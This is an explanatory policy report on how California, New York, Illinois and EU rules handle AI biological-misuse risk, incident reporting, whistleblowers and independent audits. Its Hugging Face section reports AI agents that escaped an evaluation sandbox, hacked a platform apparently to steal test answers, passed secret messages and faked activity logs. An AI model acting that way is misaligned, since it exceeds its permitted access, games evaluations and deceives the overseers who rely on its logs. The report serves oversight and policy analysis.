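Most of what is missing from the Mythos 5.1 card isn't hazardous, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, or how much time staff had to consider the results. Secrecy is a good reason to leave out the experts' attack scenarios and a fair reason to leave out sample questions, though even these can be partly published. McCaslin and colleagues give an example with the pathogen and procedure blacked out, and readers can still see what sort of task it is and how long an answer it needs.

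McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give the details that really are dangerous to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the public report. The company then loses no marks for leaving the details out. The EU arrangement is similar, except that the AI Office gets the whole unredacted report and the public may get only a summary. The European Commission's chapter requires the office to keep the material confidential.

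A fuller confidential version is the best available option, but it has two drawbacks. An office that holds the unredacted biological reports of every leading developer is an attractive target for spies. Readers could also take too much reassurance from a statement that an institute has received the details, unless the institute says whether it read them and what it thought of them.

The office also needs staff who can understand what it receives. When the experts who led the drafting of this part of the code presented it in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computation threshold within a few years. Without enough biologists, the office could have all the evidence about a model and still be unable to tell whether the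 company had interpreted it correctly.

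## Reporting incidents and suspicious use after release

A model report describes what the developer knew on release day. Once people start using the model, the developer discovers things it could not have learned from tests, such as who is asking about dangerous viruses and which requests its filters miss. The laws require the developer to report very little of this, because most reporting duties begin only after someone has been harmed.

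### What counts as an incident, and the deadlines

Under SB 53, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident", and the text that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
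- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define the term identically, and that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The EU code has its own list, which Kodama and Chen summarise by type of harm.

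| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
| New York | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | State authorities |
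| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | European AI Office |

A Californian report can be very short, since it needs only the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the EU code, a company also has to explain the root cause, the chain of events and what it has done in response. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

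Neither kind of report is routinely made public. California exempts both from its public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year.

### A user who has hurt nobody

Suppose all these rules are in force and apply to Larkfield. In March, one of its users starts asking about a dangerous virus. Over six weeks, the questions move from general virology to growing the virus at home and buying supplies without attracting attention. Larkfield's filters block most of the requests. On April 20, an employee who monitors use reads the conversations and concludes that the user may be planning an attack. Nobody has been hurt, and Larkfield doesn't know whether the user has any lab equipment.

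California's SB 53 does not require Larkfield to report this case, because the weights are safe, the model did not escape or deceive anybody, and no catastrophic risk has materialised. The law's 24-hour duty applies only when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and a person's misuse of a model is not an incident until somebody comes to harm. Read literally, SB 53 would not oblige Larkfield to warn anyone even if the user said they would attack on Saturday.

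New York and Illinois share California's definition, so Larkfield has nothing to report there either, and their shorter deadlines don't apply. The EU code doesn't require an incident report either, because none of its four types of harm has occurred. If the case changed Larkfield's view of the model's risks, it should appear in an updated model report, perhaps months later.

The next table follows the same user further. It assumes that the model contributed to whatever happened.

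| What happens next | The three states | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police find virus cultures in the user's garage | No report | No report |
| The user catches the virus and becomes seriously ill | Probably no report | Within 15 days |
| The user dies | Probably no report | Within 10 days |
| An attack kills 60 people | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours in California and Illinois if others are in imminent danger | Within 10 days |

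The word "probably" is needed because one illness or death falls far short of the harm in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that a single death during preparations for something much bigger is harm from such a risk, but the argument would be strained.

SB 53 allows Larkfield to call the police on April 20 but doesn't require it to, even though a warning would do the most good at that stage.

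Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to mass harm gives governments little new information. This is slightly too harsh for biology, because an outbreak can look natural for weeks and a report from Larkfield might be the first sign that somebody had caused it. But Larkfield would have to connect the outbreak to one of its users, and California's 15-day reporting period would not start until it did.

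### Five cases from Anthropic

Companies rarely publish what their monitoring finds, so evidence of this kind is scarce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is an exception, and includes five cases of biological research using Claude. Two involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties.

| What the users were doing | What the filters did |
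| --- | --- |
| Applying for a grant for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread, at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Drafting a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour | Let it through, because the work focused on weakening a virus |
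| Building a catalogue of animal venoms and software for designing new compounds from them, with painkillers as one stated aim | Let most of it through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through |

The chikungunya case began with a single blocked request. The grant application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, and that mismatch led Anthropic to investigate further. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive questions that Claude would refuse.

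In May 2026 Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator was back within days, and the research continued. Claude later helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

Anthropic doesn't name the authorities. It also describes bans in the other cases, but says only that, across the whole report, it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It says it banned the users in the venom and toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions. Their biology work alone might not have been enough for a ban, since Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new compounds with plausible medical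 uses.

Intent was unclear in all five cases. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals can help spot a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also produce the knowledge or material for a pandemic. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. That looks suspicious, though a scientist might do the same to protect unpublished work.

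None of these cases would count as a critical safety incident under California law, because nobody was harmed. Anthropic published them voluntarily, about four months after it had acted on most of them. A health or intelligence agency would presumably want to know about a covert bird flu programme sooner. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own service for biological weapons development.

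The cases are weaker evidence about how common such misuse is. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and outsiders can't check its interpretation because it understandably withheld the institutions, countries and techniques. All five also involve users who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, which may reflect where its investigators were looking more than where the danger lies. None involves a lone novice, the type of attacker that most companies' lower capability thresholds are about.

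### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a hacking incident tested the reporting rules for the first time. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the test's answers. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

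KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it five days later.

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out the first and third kinds of incident. The damage was far below $1 billion, which ruled out the second, so the only kind that could still apply was deception by the model.

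The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, though KQED reads it as excluding safety evaluations like OpenAI's. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. In July they were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later that month Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own, which did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

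More evidence came out in late August, after the hearing. METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is deception on almost any definition. It remains unclear whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part to satisfy, since a break-in with limited damage is far less severe than mass casualties. The state's answer was reasonable on August 10, but it would be harder to defend now.

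California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued the matter beyond the reporting threshold. His office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, CalMatters reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

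Some of this applies to biology. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery depends on the company's monitoring, and OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The victim raised the alarm in that case, but a biological project has no victim to do so until people fall ill. If the developer misses the warning signs, probably nobody else will see them.

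The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, mostly doesn't apply to biological misuse, where the deception usually comes from the user. Suppose Larkfield discovers that for a week anyone could get past its biology filters with a simple trick, and that several hundred people did. If nobody was harmed, SB 53 would not require Larkfield to tell the state, even though other developers and DNA suppliers would want to know about the failure.

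### Why an agency can't take every alert

A rule could require developers to report suspicious use as well as harm, but if they had to forward every alert, the agency would receive more than it could review.

Say Larkfield handles 5 million biology conversations a month, and 10 of them come from people who are trying to cause harm. Its alarm catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the harmless conversations. The share of alerts that are real is

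p × s / ( p × s + (1 − p) × f )

Here p is the share of conversations that are harmful (2 in a million), s is the share of those that the alarm catches (0.9), and f is the false alarm rate (0.005). The result is about 0.00036, or roughly 1 real alert in 2,800. Larkfield gets 9 real alerts and about 25,000 false ones. If officials spent 20 minutes on each alert, they would need more than 50 full-time staff for this one company. An alarm with a tenth as many false alerts would still produce about 280 false alerts for every real one.

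Larkfield's staff could review the alerts first. If they dismissed 99% of the false ones and kept 8 of the 9 real ones, the agency would receive about 258 cases a month, and 1 in 32 would be real. The agency could manage that workload, but two of the ten harmful conversations would never reach it.

Counting alerts by account would help further. Suppose the 5 million conversations come from 500,000 people with ten each, and Larkfield looks only at accounts with at least three alerts. If false alarms were random, only about seven harmless users would reach three. But a virologist may set off the alarm every week, and if one user in a thousand does that sort of work, most of those 500 people would be on the list. The threshold would therefore exclude harmless users who set off only an occasional alert, leaving mainly experts whose legitimate work looks dangerous.

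Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search had started from institutions Anthropic already considered a concern.

Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring companies to report information that would change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. They would require rapid reports only for the most severe events and let companies report the rest periodically, in anonymised or aggregated form.

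For biology, that could mean two duties. A company would quickly notify the authorities once trained staff had reviewed a case and found reasonable grounds to think that somebody was preparing an attack. Every few months, it would also report how many alerts it had received, how many its staff had reviewed, what they did about them, and any serious failures of its filters. Larkfield's user from April would fall under the first duty, and the week-long gap in its filters under the second.

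Either duty could discourage companies from looking for misuse, because a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena raise the same concern about risk assessments, and propose minimum requirements for how the assessments are done. Minimum requirements for misuse monitoring would have to include keeping some records. Some business customers use AI services under zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their conversations, and the chikungunya platform used such an arrangement to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires at least some retention. Hospitals and drug companies have good reasons to want none, so legislators would have to decide how much privacy to give up for monitoring.

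### Staff who report on their employer

When a developer has no duty to report, or ignores one, the authorities may depend on its staff to tell them. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or punish them for doing so. This protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

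Covered employees have fairly strong protection. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a reprisal such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

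The main criticism of California's AI whistleblower protections is that they cover too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because an older section of California's labour code protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Kodama and Chen note that such breaches include false statements about catastrophic risk and violations of the company's own safety framework.

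The gap is in dangers that break no law, which can be very serious, as in the case of Larkfield's user. If Larkfield decides not to call the police, the monitoring employee who read the conversations is probably a covered employee and could go to the attorney general. A database engineer who saw them would not be covered. The older law wouldn't help the engineer either unless Larkfield's framework had promised to refer such cases to the authorities, because otherwise Larkfield broke no rule by staying silent. The definition is also limited to employees, so it probably leaves out contractors, who may do some of the monitoring.

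Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against anyone who does work for them, in any job, and who has reasonable grounds for telling the authorities about systemic risks. They must remind their workers of this policy every year, and the AI Office has an online form for such reports. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also given enforceable protection to people whose contracts are governed by EU law.

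Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California. If a safety researcher in San Francisco wrote to the AI Office about a biological risk, the company's promise under the code would cover them, but the directive probably wouldn't. SB 53's special protection wouldn't apply either, because its list of authorities doesn't include foreign regulators.

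## Having the work checked by outsiders

A regulator that depends on employees to come forward learns only what they notice and are willing to report. Outsiders can tell it more if the developer gives them enough access and they are free to publish what they find. Access and freedom to publish vary so much that "independently evaluated" in a model report means very little on its own.

### Four kinds of check

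An expert hired to run a test can usually use the model for a week or two and measures one thing, such as how well it solves laboratory problems. An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months and can see unreleased models, internal records and some of the staff. A compliance auditor checks the company's files against the law and the company's own framework. A government tester does much the same work as a hired expert, and may also know from classified sources what real attackers have tried.

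| Who checks | What they usually see | Who gets the results | Filing | Conduct | Adequacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired expert | The model, sometimes with its filters off | The developer, and the public if the contract allows | No | Very little | In part |
| Embedded assessor | Internal models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | The developer, and the public after redactions | Possible, but rarely the purpose | Yes, within the scope | Yes, within the scope |
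| Compliance auditor | Unredacted documents, records of decisions, internal controls | The developer, the state, and the public after redactions | Yes | Yes | Only if the law asks for it |
| Government tester | The model, sometimes internal documents | The developer and the government, which decide what to release | No | Very little | In part |

Larkfield ran its uplift trial with 24 people and then trained the model for another month. A hired expert would probably discover neither fact, although testing the finished model might show that it was better at biology than the company thought. An auditor would find the extra month in the training records and then have to decide whether the added training violated a framework that never defined "new model". The auditor would also see how small the trial was, but might have no duty to comment on it. An embedded assessor could say that 24 people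 were too few, if the agreement with Larkfield covered biology. A government tester might be the only one who could say whether Larkfield had assumed the right kind of attacker.

### What the laws require

The EU code goes furthest in requiring outside tests of the model itself. In addition to running its own tests, a company must choose qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, including biological misuse. It can skip this step if test scores suggest that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions could apply quite often in biology, because many of the tests have become too easy for current models and qualified evaluators are scarce.

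California's SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators. A company that used none can say so and comply. A summer 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and send the results to the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes that version and several other California AI bills that lost their audit requirements or failed.

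ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, is more favourable to the law. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify it. It still concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

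ARI's criticism has held up well so far. The government can verify compliance mostly through the attorney general's power to investigate and sue, and the attorney general used that power against OpenAI only after another company had discovered a break-in. A badly designed biology test leaves no victim to complain, so the state would have little reason to investigate.

New York has the same gap. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that outside assessment is the standard remedy for the incentive to write an undemanding framework, and notes that aviation, nuclear engineering and pharmaceuticals all require external verification.

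### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the listed requirements do not include expertise in biology.

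In the audit report, the auditor must judge whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the authority to do their job. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed.

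Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The audit should be fairly good at establishing whether a company did what it promised. If Larkfield promised a trial before every release, the auditor can ask for the records of each one. But because companies set their own thresholds, the auditor has no clear basis for objecting to a weak threshold. The House draft from Obernolte and Trahan would go further by having auditors assess twice a year whether a developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and would give them access to unredacted documents, staff and records.

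### California's voluntary scheme

California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 813, which takes effect on January 1. Under the law, developers can choose whether to have their AI systems assessed by independent verification organisations, which must meet requirements for expertise, methods and independence. The state's Government Operations Agency directs the scheme, and working groups will help identify safety standards, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

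McNerney paired SB 813 with AB 1405, a bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to set up a registry of AI auditors. The June version of SB 813 would have let the state suspend or remove an auditor for misrepresenting findings, having a conflict of interest or keeping poor records. Supporters described the two bills together as a voluntary framework.

The June version also distinguished between a minimum standard, which would test whether a system obeyed state law, and an advanced one, which would test, among other things, whether the measures against foreseeable misuse were adequate. If the working groups keep that idea, a verification organisation could tell Larkfield that 24 people were too few, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. But Larkfield would have to ask for the assessment, and the companies most likely to ask are those that expect to do well.

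One expert told CIO Dive that she saw the framework as a first step towards audits that are "required or expected". Insurers and large customers could speed this up by insisting on an assessment before they do business with a developer.

### Who tests biology now

Most outside checks for biological risk are still tests that the developer arranges before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams use their own methods to assess "wet lab planning feasibility", among other abilities. OpenAI also arranged for SecureBio to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the Astra tests led it to fix a weakness in the model's refusals. SecureBio publishes its own reports, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

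SecureBio's work is better than what was usual a year ago. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reviewed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Developers set the terms in confidential contracts, and some didn't name their evaluators. The assessments were also one-off, so a company could later change its model or filters without telling the evaluators.

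A few government institutes have had deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and internal documents. The UK AI Security Institute has published more about biology than most, but its figures on how long experts took to get past safeguards don't identify the models. Leaving out the names probably helps the institute keep companies' cooperation, since testing is voluntary, but it also means a hospital choosing between two models can't use the results.

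The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models by agreement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the center, under its earlier name, and its British counterpart as outside testers of o3. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model and the final candidates. It reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the public may learn only what the company chooses to publish.

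### Assessors inside the companies

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The table covers five of the arrangements the two companies had announced by mid-November.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Six people with employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
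| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Six people for four months, with selected models and records and pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |
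| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model at different stages, its test runs and monitoring records | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception | A handful of models for six weeks from early December | No results on models used only in-house; OpenAI can request redactions |

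None of these five arrangements lists biological misuse among its subjects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the focus as alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. The safeguards are those for models during training and internal use, not the filters that stop a customer from getting help with a virus.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than the others, but SecureBio has the most biological expertise. Anthropic could considerably improve its biological checks by giving two or three SecureBio scientists the same terms as METR.

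GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends covering at least three areas first: how companies monitor AI agents in-house, how they limit what those agents can do, and whether their models are aligned. These come first because outsiders can learn very little about them from the public product, whereas they can test a public chatbot's biology filters from outside the company.

But much of the evidence about biological risk is internal too. Only someone with inside access can read the raw results of an uplift trial, test the version without refusals, or see whom the company has approved for trusted access. An assessor with that access could also look up when engineers loosened a filter, which SecureBio had to infer from falling scores. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least once a quarter, which would suit biology well because filters can change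 within a week.

### What embedded assessors may publish

An outside assessor's right to publish is less useful if the company can remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with its main conclusions intact, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

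Anthropic made no cuts to an earlier review, although it then had the right to block the review altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and the reviewers made minor wording changes after the company commented. The difference probably has more to do with access than with Anthropic's attitude, since reviewers who have seen only a report have little confidential information to reveal. As assessors see more, companies will want to redact more, and in biology they will also have safety reasons to do so.

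The right to describe redactions is therefore important. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

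Transluce has similar rights. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see what the public doesn't. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house. If the same rule applied to biology, assessors could not publish results about a helpful-only model unless OpenAI had released it.

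NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

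The lack of a standard explains why a first attempt might be clumsy, but not why its scope was narrower than Altman promised. Access to messages also matters. If a biologist at Larkfield had written to a colleague that 24 people were too few, that message, unlike the trial's final report, would show that the company knew about the weakness when it published its conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

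*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for how far readers can rely on an audit. Higher levels require more access and time, and leave fewer ways for the auditor to be wrong.

| Level | Time | What the auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters that the auditor can switch off; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
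| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; unredacted safety documents; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
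| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the computing hardware; inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, while levels 3 and 4 would need new technology and might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Many of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in demand for audits as well as experience of what goes wrong.

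SecureBio's April test of GPT-5.5 had some features of level 1, such as access to several versions of the model and testing with the outer filters switched off. But it was much shorter than a level 1 check and didn't examine how OpenAI made its decisions. METR's access at Anthropic looks more like level 2 but concerns other risks. No published check of a biological claim seems to have reached level 2.

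At that level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one the company sells. In biology, the auditor can repeat benchmarks, which are cheap to run, but not a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which cost more than the minimum estimate for the whole audit. The auditor would have to check the trial's records instead, and perhaps watch part of the next one.

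Sampling also limits what an auditor can find. Suppose Larkfield's staff reviewed 300 suspicious accounts last year and mishandled six of them. An auditor who reads 30 of the files at random has about a 47% chance of picking at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6). For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read nearly 120. The auditor would also have to recognise the mistake, which may require a virologist.

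Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can be misleading about the rest. For example, an auditor might find that Larkfield's public chatbot is well protected but never look at the less restricted version it offers to universities. A favourable result can also go out of date after a filter changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a biological safeguard, the conditions could include the version of the filter and the rules for trusted access.

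### Who pays

Under Illinois's law, a developer hires its own auditor. An auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for an auditor known to be lenient.

Financial auditing has the same problem, and the United States deals with it partly by having a separate board oversee the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

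One way to do this would be through a common fund. In a regulatory framework published in June 2026, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. A similar levy could pay for the audits, with the state choosing the auditor. This would be the best of the available fixes, since the company would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly.

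Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. An unpaid assessor may still hesitate to publish something that could keep it from being invited back. Commercial interest can also take other forms. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He says Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

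### Who is qualified, and who has clearance

A good biological audit needs people who know how a laboratory works, how to get the best performance from a model, and how to examine a company's records. Few people can do all three. Industry groups opposing AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but they were right that resources for such complex work are lacking.

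People with the skills to do these audits move between organizations, including AI companies and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, and a strict rule against them could leave almost no one to do the audits.

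One answer, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is for a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in subcontractors for subjects such as biosafety. Larkfield's auditor would then need to know which questions to give a virologist, but wouldn't need to be one. The contract would still have to require biological expertise, because a firm that employs no biologists could meet Illinois's requirement of expertise in AI safety and audit a company's biological safeguards.

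Secrecy further limits who can do the checking. A private evaluator without security clearance can't use classified information about what hostile states or groups are trying to do, so it may test for the wrong attacker. Brundage and colleagues expect clearances to become necessary mainly at level 4. Most checks of conduct don't need them, because training records and the size of a trial are company secrets at most. For questions about real attackers, a government institute could review the company's scenario and tell the auditor whether it is realistic without explaining why. The auditor would have to trust that answer, but this is better than not checking the scenario at all.

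### What to audit against

Auditors have no equivalent of detailed accounting rules for deciding whether a model's biological risk is acceptable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, where the science is younger than in biology, but a claim that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" to biological misuse is just as hard to verify.

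Some standards exist for how evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to have a policy for handling dangerous flaws. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, developers get advance warning of the most severe flaws, including ways past safeguards that could help with biological attacks. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still have no agreed threshold for when a model gives too much biological help.

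The industry groups' objection seems to imply that required audits should wait for such standards. The wait could be long, since auditors learn what a standard needs partly by trying to audit without one. Waiting would also delay checks that don't depend on unsettled questions about biological risk, such as checking how many people took part in a trial, which version of the model they used, or whether the company ran another trial and left it out of the report.

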